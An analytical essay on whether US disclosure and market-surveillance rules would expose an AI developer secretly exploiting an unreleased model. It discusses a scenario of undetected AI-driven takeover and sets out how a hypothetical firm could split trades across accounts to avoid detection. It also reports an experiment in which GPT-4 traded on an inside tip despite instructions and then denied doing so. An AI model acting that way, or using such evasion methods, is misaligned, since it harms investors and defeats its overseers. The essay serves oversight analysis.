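# Would existing securities, lobbying and merger disclosure rules reveal a company exploiting an unreleased AI lead?

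## What an unreleased AI lead is and what it takes for a filing to reveal one

Disclosure rules are laws that require companies, investors and political donors to report certain acts to a regulator or the public. In the United States they cover, among other things, large holdings of listed shares, paid lobbying, political donations and company takeovers. Legislators wrote them to protect investors, voters and competition, without AI in mind. A developer that kept a much stronger AI system to itself could use it to trade, influence politics or gain control of other firms, and disclosure rules cover parts of all three. Whether the filings would let an outsider work out what the developer was doing depends on the rule.

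A developer has an unreleased lead when it uses its best AI system internally and that system is better than anything others can get.

### How a developer comes to hold a lead

Most commercial models spend some time in this state. A company can start using a model as soon as training produces something that works, but it waits for safety tests, safeguards against misuse and enough computing capacity to serve customers before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "internal deployment" for when only the organisation that developed a system can use it. Its older examples include OpenAI's GPT-4, which the company had in-house for six months before releasing it, and Voice Engine, which it finished in late 2022, more than a year before the public could use it.

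The clearest case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and the tests the company ran, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. Because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer at first withheld from the public entirely, and remarked that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself.

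The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with extra precautions and offered Claude Mythos 5, which it did not consider safe for general use, to selected partners first. A release therefore may not end a company's lead, because the version on sale may be more restricted than the one it uses internally.

OpenAI's work in mathematics shows a similar interval between internal use and release. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in February. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes that model as unreleased and presents results from another internal system.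 On 1 August the programmer Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of this second system as an early version of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that customers got GPT-6 Astra in early September, which was at least a month after OpenAI had begun using the early version.

Outsiders know about all of these cases because the developers announced them. The cases are therefore decent evidence that a gap of weeks or months is ordinary, but very poor evidence of how a company would behave if it wanted to hide one. An unreleased model also isn't always a lead, because a rival may have an equally good unreleased model, and nobody outside the two companies could compare them.

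### The argument that nobody outside would see it

Stix and colleagues expect companies to start withholding AI systems on purpose, for two reasons. First, researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a system that can do their work may be worth more when used to build its successor than when used to serve customers. Second, a company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to take the whole market has little reason to sell rivals a tool that would help them catch up.

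From there, Stix and colleagues argue that a company's power could grow undetected. Outsiders have been able to follow AI progress partly by tracking chips and data centres, because better models needed more of both, but better algorithms don't. The paper starts from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which means that after a year a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing. It then supposes that an AI system working as a researcher raises the figure to ninefold. At that rate, a year of ordinary progress takes half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. (The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but going from 3 to 9 only doubles the speed. Tripling it would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a year of ordinary progress would take four months.) Each improved system then replaces its predecessor as researcher, and the process repeats.

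Outsiders can test a publicly sold model and notice that it has improved, but they can't test a model that never leaves the company. Stix and colleagues conclude that a runaway improvement in AI might happen without any warning visible from outside. They also conclude that the company, or a few people inside it, could use the result to outcompete human-run firms in almost any sector and, in the worst case, to threaten elected government.

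Their calculation is hypothetical, and they say they had little public information about what companies do internally. Anthropic has since applied a very similar test to Mythos. It asked whether AI-driven research was compressing two years of progress into one, which is the same doubling of speed, and concluded that it was not. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to other causes, and was less confident in that conclusion than for any previous model. This is a company's judgement of its own product as of April 2026, so it is weak evidence, but it does suggest that the scenario was close enough to need ruling out.

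The argument is weakest at the step from capability to power. A company can improve its software without outsiders knowing, but to turn a better model into money or influence it has to deal with them, whether by buying shares, making donations or taking over another company. Many such dealings oblige someone to file a record. Stix and colleagues expect AI to thin out the paper trail, since a scheme that needs few human helpers leaves fewer people who might write something down. That is plausible for what happens inside the company, but less so for its dealings with outsiders, where the company or the other party may have a duty to report however few people took part. Their survey of existing law covers AI statutes and bills, and industries that handle hazards such as pathogens and pesticides, but not the laws that govern trading, donations or takeovers.

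### The argument that markets would notice

The opposing view is that such a valuable secret would show up in financial markets, where many people stand to make money by noticing things early. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI and business, has made statements supporting both views. He reportedly said in 2024 that traders would be the first to spot such a system. In March 2026, according to gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he wrote that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". The site labels its article AI-generated, so the quotation may not be exact, but Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* paraphrases the same claim.

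The two remarks are compatible, since an owner can try to keep a system secret and fail because its trades give it away. According to gentic.news, the sign would be a long run of unusual profits at one fund or trading desk, though it concedes that this would stay ambiguous and deniable for a considerable time. That seems right, because some funds do have years of excellent returns, though rarely, and their competitors do not usually attribute them to a superhuman AI. Mollick's premise is also open to some doubt. A model that reads prices and public news lacks the private information that some human traders have, so a lead in general ability might not turn into an equal lead in trading.

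Share prices could also signal a lead, regardless of who is trading. September 2026 offered a rough test, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as versatile as an educated adult. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that on the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that shares are a bad gauge because they reflect many things at once and because the two leading labs are private.

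Halperin would instead watch real interest rates, the return on government bonds after inflation. By his rule of thumb, they should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth. They have risen three to four points since 2021. He attributes some of that rise to spending by the big technology companies, but Astra added little to it. He also pointed to Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's finding that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. If investors had taken those releases as news of faster growth, yields should have risen.

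All of this evidence concerns announced models. Investors can only price what they know or guess, and they have not seen an unreleased lead. If a public launch moves shares in two directions and barely affects bond yields, prices will probably not reveal an unreleased model. The owner's trades would move prices somewhat, but other traders would see the movement without knowing the reason.

### Five questions for any disclosure rule

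Filings have an advantage over prices because they usually name somebody. Leaving aside the newer laws that make AI developers report on their models, whether a rule could reveal a company exploiting an unreleased lead depends on five questions.

1. What triggers a record? The trigger is the act or amount that obliges someone to make a record or a filing, for instance a purchase above a certain size.
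2. What does the record say? It may give a name and a sum but leave out the purpose, or it may name a subsidiary and omit the beneficial owner, the person or company that in the end controls or profits from the asset.
3. Who reads it? The public can look up some filings, while others go to a regulator in confidence.
4. How late does it arrive? The reporting lag is the time between an act and the day someone outside the company can read about it.
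5. Does it point to AI as the cause?

A rule has to do well on every one of these, because a failure anywhere defeats detection. With no trigger there is nothing to read. A prompt public filing that names only a shell company leads nowhere, and a full and accurate one that arrives after the event warns nobody. The requirements also compound. If a rule met each of them four times in five, and the five were independent, it would meet all of them only about one time in three. (Those odds are purely illustrative.)

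The time companies have used models internally before disclosing or releasing them gives a rough scale for judging whether a filing comes too late. Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before publishing its system card. OpenAI used Astra for at least a month before release and kept GPT-4 internal for six months. A filing that became public three months after a trade would have come too late for Mythos or Astra but in time for GPT-4. A late filing can still help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but by then the company has its profits and everyone else probably has a comparable model.

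Identifying AI as the cause of an unusual act is probably the hardest task. One good record can be enough to show that an act is unusual, but attributing it to AI takes some reason to prefer that explanation to others. For example, if a trading subsidiary makes money on nine trades out of ten, a regulator could see the same records whether the cause was a leaked document, a gifted team, a lucky year or a superhuman model.

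Learning that the trader uses AI would reveal little, because large funds already use it. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes Man Group using a language model to draft the rationale for trades and flag oddities in data, and Bridgewater requiring a portfolio manager to sign off on any trade its system suggests. To distinguish a trader exploiting an unreleased model from these funds, an outsider would need to know both that the trader's results are beyond what any model on sale could deliver and that its owner has a better model. Trading records can help show the first, and the developer's own test results can help show the second. Knowing only the second is not enough. For example, anyone who read the system card in April 2026 knew that Anthropic had Mythos, but could not infer from that how the company was using it.

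### The example company

A hypothetical company, not modeled on any real firm, makes the five questions easier to apply. It is a private US AI developer, so its shares do not trade on an exchange. Its best system is well ahead of anything on sale, only its staff can use it, and they have told nobody outside the company about it.

On Monday 4 January 2027, the company begins trading with $4 billion through a subsidiary, a separate legal entity it owns, and lets the system choose the trades. It builds up a 4.9% holding in one listed firm and enters total return swaps on a further 6%. A total return swap is a contract, typically with a bank, through which an investor takes on the gains and losses of a share without owning it. These swaps are cash-settled, so the two sides exchange money, not shares. When the share price moves, the company gains or loses as if it owned 10.9% of the firm.

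The company lobbies the federal government with its own staff rather than a hired lobbying firm, and gives $50 million to political groups. It buys one firm outright for $120 million. It also makes a $2 billion licence-and-hire deal with another firm, licensing that firm's technology and hiring its key staff without buying it.

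## What market surveillance systems record and what sets off an alert

The example company's first share purchase would leave a detailed record within days. Brokers and exchanges in the United States report every order in listed shares and options, whatever its size, to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that regulators can search but the public can't.

Getting anyone to look at the record is harder. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, is consulting on an overhaul of the database. According to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the database took in 154 trillion entries in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. Presumably almost all of them describe ordinary business.

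### One order, from broker to database

In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the CAT. Before the CAT, SEC staff combined separate records from each market with trading data they requested from brokers through "blue sheets". This was slow and led to errors.

Suppose the subsidiary asks its broker to buy 50,000 shares. The broker reports the order, including the stock's symbol, the number of shares, any price limit and any special instructions. When it passes the order to an exchange, both report the transfer. They also report every change, cancellation and completed trade. Each report carries an identifier for the order, and the contractor that runs the database uses these identifiers to link the reports into a single history. The contractor belongs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers.

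Reports on an order placed on Monday 4 January are due by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. Regulators can see the raw version on Wednesday morning and a corrected, linked version early the following week.

The CAT labels each customer's trades with an identifier instead of a name. A broker converts the customer's taxpayer number into a code, and a separate part of the database converts that code into the identifier. The identifier should be the same at every broker, so a regulator can follow one trader across several accounts without knowing who it is. Brokers keep the names in their own files, and the regulator has to ask for them.

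Only authorised staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may search the data, and only for regulatory work. No one else learns what it contains unless a regulator brings a case and describes the trades in public.

### Markets outside the database

The CAT covers only listed shares, listed options and shares traded over the counter, so the company could trade in many other markets that the CAT doesn't cover. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and most swaps, and relies on the futures exchanges for much of the daily surveillance. It also oversees US-registered prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Brokers report corporate bond trades to a separate FINRA system.

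The SEC regulates swaps on a single company's shares, but they are reported to separate data repositories, so the CAT would not include the example company's swaps on 6% of a listed firm. The bank on the other side would probably buy shares to hedge its risk, and the CAT would record those orders as the bank's.

Records of crypto trading are less complete. Many blockchains publish every transfer, but under an address instead of a name, and trades between two customers of the same crypto exchange may appear only in that exchange's own books. For shares listed abroad, the SEC generally has to ask the foreign regulator for help. EU and UK trade reports identify clients better than the CAT does, because investment firms there send their national regulator a code that identifies the corporate client.

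A company with a good forecasting model could trade in all of these markets at once. Its profits might look unremarkable in each set of records, and no US regulator can search all the records together.

### Working backwards from news

Most insider-trading inquiries start with news that moved a share price. If one company announces a bid for another and the target's shares jump 40%, analysts at FINRA or an exchange search the preceding weeks' trades for well-timed purchases, especially by accounts that had never traded the share before. They ask the two companies and their advisers who knew about the bid in advance, and check whether any of those people are among the buyers or connected to them. For example, a buyer who used to share a flat with one of the bankers would become a suspect.

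An older trade-press report, *US SEC charges 11 with insider trading*, describes two such cases, in which the SEC's surveillance picked up unusual trades before a merger was announced. One was the insurer Liberty Mutual's 2008 takeover of Safeco, over which the SEC accused five people, including a former Goldman Sachs analyst. It accused six people over the other merger.

The SEC can also start from the trader. Its Analysis and Detection Center looks for people whose trades in several securities have all turned out improbably well. The law firm Norris McLaughlin says the unit that includes the centre has moved to the front of SEC enforcement since 2015, with five cases announced in one week of July 2022. This approach is better suited to detecting the example company because it doesn't depend on one suspicious deal, but investigators still need to find out where the trader's knowledge came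 from.

Now consider what the company's model might actually do. Suppose it predicts which shares will do slightly better than others over the next two days, and is right 53% of the time. It makes thousands of small trades a year, and nearly half of them lose money. None of them needs to come just before an announcement, so there is no date to search back from. If an investigator did look for a leak, there would be no banker and no flatmate, because the forecasts come from the company's own computers. (Whether such trading could be unlawful anyway is a separate question.)

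Alerts for market manipulation wouldn't help much either. Regulators can use the CAT's record of cancelled orders to investigate spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it plans to cancel, but a company that just forecasts well has no need to do that.

The model could still attract attention if it were good at predicting takeovers, because its trades would look like insider trading and regulators would probably ask about them. The company could avoid this by barring the model from trading shares of likely targets, though it would give up some profit.

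### How much informed trading regulators catch

Even the trading that surveillance is designed to catch seems mostly to escape it. *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2018) examined options on the target companies before 1,859 US takeovers between 1996 and 2012. Someone who knows about a bid can buy a short-dated call option, which gives the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and choose a fixed price above today's. The option costs little and pays very well if the bid arrives before it expires.

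Augustin and colleagues found abnormally high option volume before about 25% of the takeovers, and the effect was larger for this kind of option. They judged that innocent causes, such as rumours or deals that outsiders could have predicted, were unlikely to explain more than half of the abnormal activity. PBS's *Study* (2014), a news report on an earlier version of the work, reported that suspicious trades made an average profit of $1.6 million and that enforcement was rare.

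Unusual volume is an imperfect guide to insider trading, since some of it is innocent and some insiders buy shares instead of options. *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) instead uses 453 US prosecutions involving announcements from 1996 to 2016. Of these cases, 365 concerned mergers and acquisitions and 88 concerned company earnings.

The prosecution rate depends on both how often insiders trade and how often authorities catch them, and neither is known. If authorities prosecute insider trading in 3% of takeovers, that could mean that insiders traded before 20% of them and authorities caught 15% of those, or that insiders traded before only 6% and authorities caught half. Patel and Putniņš estimated the two rates together, using factors that affect one more than the other. For example, a larger SEC budget makes it easier to catch people, while more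 advisers on a deal means more people who could trade on it.

Patel and Putniņš concluded that insider trading occurs in about one in five mergers and acquisitions and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements, and that authorities detect and prosecute roughly 15% of it. That share rose over time, reaching as much as 30% for earnings announcements in 2016. They attribute part of the increase to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which began in 2010.

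These numbers depend heavily on the statistical model, because nobody can inspect the undetected cases. They also measure how often authorities catch people who broke the law, and the example company may not have broken it, so the 15% doesn't apply to it directly. I expect the detection rate for skilled trading in general to be lower, because the study covers trading before dated announcements, where investigators know when to look.

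In the study, authorities were more likely to catch insiders when prices and volumes had jumped before the announcement, and insiders preferred heavily traded shares, where their orders are easier to hide. The example company could try to avoid notice by trading only such shares and keeping its orders small. A whistleblower might still report it, but as Stix and colleagues argued, a scheme run by AI needs fewer people, so fewer could report it.

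### What a trading record can prove

If regulators did examine all of the company's trades, they could use the Sharpe ratio to help rule out luck. This ratio, S, is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that return. Over T years, the standard error of the average is the volatility divided by √T, so the average lies S × √T standard errors above zero. This number is called the t-statistic. With S = 4 and one year of trading, t = 4. A trader with no skill would do that well about once in 30,000 attempts.

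A ratio of 4 is very high, but it doesn't require very accurate forecasts. The model that is right 53% of the time would reach it, before trading costs, by making about 4,400 independent bets of equal size in a year. It would win about 2,332 of them, compared with about 2,200 by chance.

Suppose the company divides those bets among k accounts, with different bets in each. Each account's expected profit is 1/k of the total, but its volatility is 1/√k of the total, because good and bad luck cancel out less over fewer bets. The t-statistic for each account is therefore S × √T / √k. With 16 accounts, it falls from 4 to 1. Each account would win about 146 of its 275 bets, and someone betting by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in six. Two or three of the 16 accounts would probably lose money over the year.

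If regulators watched 100,000 accounts whose owners had no skill at all, about 16,000 would look at least as good as a typical one of these. Only about three would look as good as the sixteen combined. Knowing that the accounts have a common owner therefore makes the difference between a short list of suspects and a hopeless one. (Splitting only works if the accounts hold different bets. Sixteen copies of the same portfolio would each show t = 4, and the matching trades would be easy to spot.)

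A short lead also makes the company's trading harder to detect. Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before disclosing it. Over that period, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 4 has a t-statistic of only about 1.4, even if all the trades are in a single account. Reaching a t-statistic of 4 in six weeks would require a Sharpe ratio of nearly 12.

A high t-statistic makes luck an unlikely explanation for trading profits, but it doesn't identify the cause, so it is not evidence of an offence. Market makers, which earn a small margin on a huge number of trades, can have very high Sharpe ratios without breaking any law.

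### The cost and privacy of the audit trail

Finding a common owner has become harder because the SEC has been removing identifying data from the CAT. The plan it approved in 2016 included customers' names, addresses and taxpayer numbers. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it wrote those exemptions into the plan, extended the removal of names and addresses to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete what they had already collected.

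The customer identifier remains, but it is based on the taxpayer number. If the example company traded through sixteen subsidiaries, each with its own taxpayer number, they would presumably have sixteen identifiers. A foreign customer can also have several, because different brokers may rely on different identity documents.

A separate SEC rule helps fill this gap. Anyone who trades at least $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. Trades through companies the trader controls count towards the total. With $4 billion to invest, the example company would almost certainly have to register, and would then give its large-trader number to all its brokers. The SEC would know its name and could ask the brokers for every trade under that number.

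Large-trader registration is probably the most useful record in this area, but it only shows the SEC that a company trades a lot. The recent changes also removed large-trader numbers from the CAT, so SEC staff have to request the trades through blue sheets. Brokers normally have ten business days to respond, and their responses cover only completed trades.

Cost has driven much of the other reform. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was initially over $248 million and was later cut to about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved a spending cap and allowed the exchanges to delete data after three years. If an investigator became suspicious in 2031 of the company's January 2027 trades, the CAT might no longer have any record of them, though brokers must keep some of their own records for six years.

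In April the SEC asked whether it should keep the CAT at all. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce called the database "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, and hopes the consultation will lead to a wider rethink of financial surveillance. SIFMA, a trade group for banks and brokers, argues in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should run the database and pay for it from a budget that Congress approves. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reports that the American Securities Association also wants to change how the database is funded, and that both groups want investors' personal data protected.

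The argument for the CAT is that trading is fast and spread over many venues, and no other source lets regulators follow an order across all of them. The cost overrun is also less serious when compared with the growth in data. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and by 2024 the volume was more than ten times that, while the budget had grown less than fivefold. The privacy objection seems stronger than the cost objection, to the extent that the database covers millions of investors who aren't suspected of anything.

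Losing the customer identifiers would hurt efforts to catch a company like the one in the example much more than losing the names does, since brokers still hold the names. Without the identifiers, regulators would struggle to see that accounts at two brokers belonged to the same customer unless they already suspected it. The exchanges have asked for comments on abolishing the identifiers too, but haven't formally proposed it. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that it needs them to do its job, and some brokers worried that regulators would send them more blue-sheet requests instead.

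### How Jane Street's Indian trades came to light

India's securities regulator, SEBI, learned of a trading strategy used by Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, because of a lawsuit. In 2024 Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium Management, and two former employees, alleging that the pair had taken the strategy with them. The trade publication Global Trading reports that the strategy made $1 billion in 2023. Press reports on the case revealed in April 2024 that it involved Indian options. SEBI cites those reports in the first paragraph of its order against Jane Street as the starting point of its inquiry.

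SEBI had already published research on small investors' losses in options, but it began looking at Jane Street's trades only when the lawsuit exposed them, according to the news service Informist. On 23 July 2024, SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange of India to examine the trades.

SEBI issued its interim order on 3 July 2025. According to Kansal's *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (2025), SEBI accused four Jane Street entities of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 when options on the index expired. It alleged that the firm bought bank shares and futures to hold the index up while building much larger options positions that would gain when the index fell. Fortune (2025) reported that Jane Street made $4.3 billion trading in India in a little over two years, and that SEBI ordered $570 million seized as unlawful gains.

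Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing conventional index arbitrage, profiting from price differences between an index and the shares in it. Its appeal also cites two earlier reviews, by the exchange in November 2024 and by SEBI's own surveillance department in December. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, both reportedly found no proof that the trades had moved the index to benefit the firm's options. If that is right, specialists who knew which firm to examine and could see its trades still disagreed about what the trades showed.

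SEBI lifted its trading ban on Jane Street in July 2025, after the firm put the disputed money in escrow. In October 2026, SEBI's lawyer said the matter was still under investigation, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The appeal is about which documents SEBI must hand over, and the tribunal has reserved its order, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

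The example company would probably be harder to catch than Jane Street was, because SEBI alleges that Jane Street manipulated the market, and manipulation leaves more traces than good forecasting does. Jane Street's strategy became public because two people who understood it left for a competitor and the firm sued. The example company's strategy would be less likely to come out this way, since departing employees might have little to take with them if the strategy existed only inside the model.

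## Whether insider-trading law covers a company that trades on its own AI

If regulators connected the example company's trades and ruled out luck, they would still need an offence to charge. Insider trading may not apply, even though the company profits from knowing something that the people trading with it don't. In the United States, trading on such an advantage is generally illegal only if the trader breaks a duty to someone, and a company that uses its own AI system to trade with its own money often owes nobody such a duty.

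### What the US offence requires

The US ban on insider trading grew out of Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote eight years after Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule prohibits fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. Manabat points out in *Artificial Insider* that it doesn't mention insider trading, so the SEC and the courts had to develop the ban from general ideas about duties of trust.

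Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, list five elements:

1. Someone buys or sells securities. Deciding to keep shares doesn't count.
2. The trade is "on the basis of" particular information. Some courts require proof that the trader used it, while others only require that the trader knew it at the time.
3. The information is material and nonpublic, meaning that it is not yet public and a reasonable investor would consider it important.
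4. The trade breaches a duty of trust or confidence.
5. The trader intends to deceive.

The Supreme Court has accepted two theories of whom the trader must owe a duty to. Under the first, the classical theory, insiders owe a duty to their own company's shareholders, so they must disclose what they know or not trade. The Court set the limits of this theory in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Chiarella worked for a financial printer, deduced the names of takeover targets from documents he handled, and bought their shares. The Court overturned his conviction because he was not the sellers' agent and they had placed no trust in him. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), it repeated that market participants have no general duty to one another, though people tipped by insiders can be liable in some circumstances.

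The misappropriation theory covers outsiders. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a law firm partner had traded on a client's plan to bid for another company. He owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but the Court held that trading on confidential information is fraud when it breaches a duty to the source of the information. Because the fraud lies in deceiving the source, the Court accepted that someone who tells the source about the planned trade hasn't committed this offence, although the trade may break other laws.

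(A separate SEC rule on tender offers, which are public bids for a company's shares, drops the duty requirement. It applies only to information that comes from the bidder, the target or people acting for them.)

### Trading on better analysis of public data

Suppose the company's system uses prices, accounts and news to predict which listed firms will do well. Its forecasts are nonpublic and may be very valuable. Trading on them is still lawful, because the company produced them itself and so breaches no duty to a source, and under *Chiarella* it has no duty to disclose them to the strangers who sell it shares.

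Human analysts have long relied on the same principle, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. An analyst may combine many small pieces of information into a conclusion that nobody else has reached. Michael and colleagues mention card spending, app usage and satellite images as typical pieces. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) gives the example of Dataminr, an AI company said to have spotted the Volkswagen emissions scandal from Twitter messages three days before the market reacted.

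The mosaic may include nonpublic data, as long as no single piece is both nonpublic and material and the company hasn't promised not to trade on the data. A licence for card-spending figures might include such a promise. The US test doesn't depend on how much better the analyst is than everyone else, so the size of the company's lead doesn't matter.

### Trading ahead of the company's own release

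The company could also profit from knowing its own plans. Suppose it intends to release a system in March that does the same job as a listed software firm's main product. In January it shorts the firm's shares, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

The release plan could well be material to the software firm's investors. News about an AI model can move other companies' shares, as CoreWeave's jump after Jensen Huang's remark about Astra suggests. A developer that knew about a release in advance could therefore sometimes guess which shares would move. The direction might be harder to predict, since Nvidia's own shares fell the same day.

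Even if the plan is material, the short sale seems to be lawful in the United States. The company isn't an insider of the software firm and owes that firm's shareholders no duty. It is also the source of the information, and it can't deceive itself about its own trade. A supermarket chain that planned to cut its prices could bet against a listed rival for the same reasons.

The answer changes if the plan includes someone else's confidential information. For example, the March date might depend on a chip delivery that a listed supplier has disclosed in confidence. Michael and colleagues warn that a confidentiality agreement may forbid using the information for any financial benefit, and that joint-venture documents and supplier terms may contain similar restrictions. An AI developer has many partners, so it could struggle to separate its own plans from theirs.

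Poelzig and Dittrich note that High-Flyer, an investment fund that uses AI to find trading signals, backs the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. They don't suggest that High-Flyer traded on DeepSeek's plans, but a developer with such a backer wouldn't have to build a trading operation from scratch.

### Trading on customers' confidential data

The example company keeps its best system to itself, but it may sell weaker ones. A banker might paste a draft merger agreement into the company's chatbot. If the company had promised to keep customers' data confidential and then used the draft to buy the target's shares, it would deceive the source of the information. This would be the clearest case of misappropriation the company could commit when trading other firms' shares.

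Some customers may have accepted terms of service that let the company train its models on their conversations. The company could argue that this permission covers anything the model later does, including trading. That argument seems weak, because agreeing to help improve a chatbot doesn't seem to include agreeing to let the company buy shares in a merger target, but a court would have to look at the wording of the terms.

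Intent would be harder to prove, because a model trained on millions of conversations might absorb a merger plan without any employee noticing and then recommend the target's shares. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to focus on the people around the model. Employees who give a trading model access to confidential data, or who consciously avoid finding out what it can access, may create liability for their firm. No reported case has dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model.

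An instruction not to trade on such information may not be enough. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which Manabat and Poelzig and Dittrich both discuss, GPT-4 acted as a trading agent with instructions not to use inside information. When it received a tip about an upcoming takeover, it bought the target's shares anyway, then denied using the tip. This was a laboratory test of an old model, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen today.

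Brokers and investment advisers must also maintain policies to prevent misuse of material nonpublic information. The SEC can act against them for weak controls even if nobody trades. A subsidiary that invests only its parent's money may be neither a broker nor an adviser, in which case this duty wouldn't apply. Most of the evidence of what data the model used would then be in the company's own logs.

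### Buying the company's own shares

If the company were listed and bought back its shares while hiding a major advance, the classical theory would apply directly. The sellers would be its own shareholders, giving up shares that might jump in value when the company revealed the system. Insiders must disclose what they know or abstain from trading, and US appeals courts have applied this rule to companies that trade in their own shares.

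The example company isn't listed, but Rule 10b-5 covers "any security", including private shares. Private developers sometimes buy shares back from current and former staff. The company isn't hiding the unreleased system from current staff who use it. But an engineer who left two years ago doesn't know about it, and if the company bought her shares without telling her, she would have a good argument that it had defrauded her.

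US law restricts the company most in this case, but it still doesn't guarantee disclosure, because the company can comply by keeping the system secret and not buying the shares.

### Employees and the Panuwat case

An employee who trades on the company's secrets without permission deceives the employer, so the misappropriation theory applies. A researcher who shorted the software firm's stock for himself before the March release might commit fraud, even though the company could lawfully make the same trade. Courts are still deciding in *SEC v. Panuwat* how far the theory extends to shares of other companies.

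Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a US drug company that was seeking bids from others in the industry. According to Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024), he learned confidential information about the bidding and within hours bought call options on Incyte, another drug company. Medivation's news could be expected to lift Incyte's shares as well. Trading one company's securities using confidential information about another, economically linked company is called shadow trading, and this was the SEC's first such case.

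In April 2024 a jury in the civil case found Panuwat liable, and the judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40. Freshfields describes this as three times his profit, but it gives the profit as $120,031.32, and three times that is about $360,000, so the court presumably used a lower profit figure. Prosecutors didn't bring criminal charges, and Medivation itself faced no liability.

Panuwat appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, heard the case on 11 June 2026. Much of the argument concerned Medivation's insider-trading policy. The policy barred staff from using confidential information to trade in the securities of "another publicly traded company", and then listed types of company, including competitors and partners. Panuwat says the list was complete and didn't cover Incyte, whose drugs treated different cancers from Medivation's.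 The trial judge had held that the word "including" meant the list only gave examples.

Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge VanDyke called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy" and thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat. Judge Nguyen was more doubtful about the defence and suggested that the SEC could still win if there was any evidence that the two companies competed. Akin Gump expects that Panuwat's best realistic result is a new trial. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026) also describes the judges as apparently divided. The court does not appear to have ruled by early October 2026. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to recognise shadow trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider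 Trading*.

Even a complete win for the SEC wouldn't obviously affect the example company. The SEC argues that Panuwat deceived Medivation, which had trusted him with its information. If Medivation's board had instead decided to buy Incyte options with the company's money, the board would not have deceived Medivation. It might have wronged the bidders, since companies discussing a sale usually promise each other confidentiality. But an AI developer that trades on its own unreleased model may not have promised anyone confidentiality.

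The judges also discussed whether a written policy would override the general duty an employee owes when trusted with information. If it does, an employer could decide by contract which trades its staff may make. Even if it doesn't, *O'Hagan* suggests that an employer who knows about a trade and approves it has not been deceived. Directors owe duties to the company's shareholders, who could sue if executives kept the profits for themselves but would have less reason to complain if the profits went to the company.

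### The European Union's wider ban

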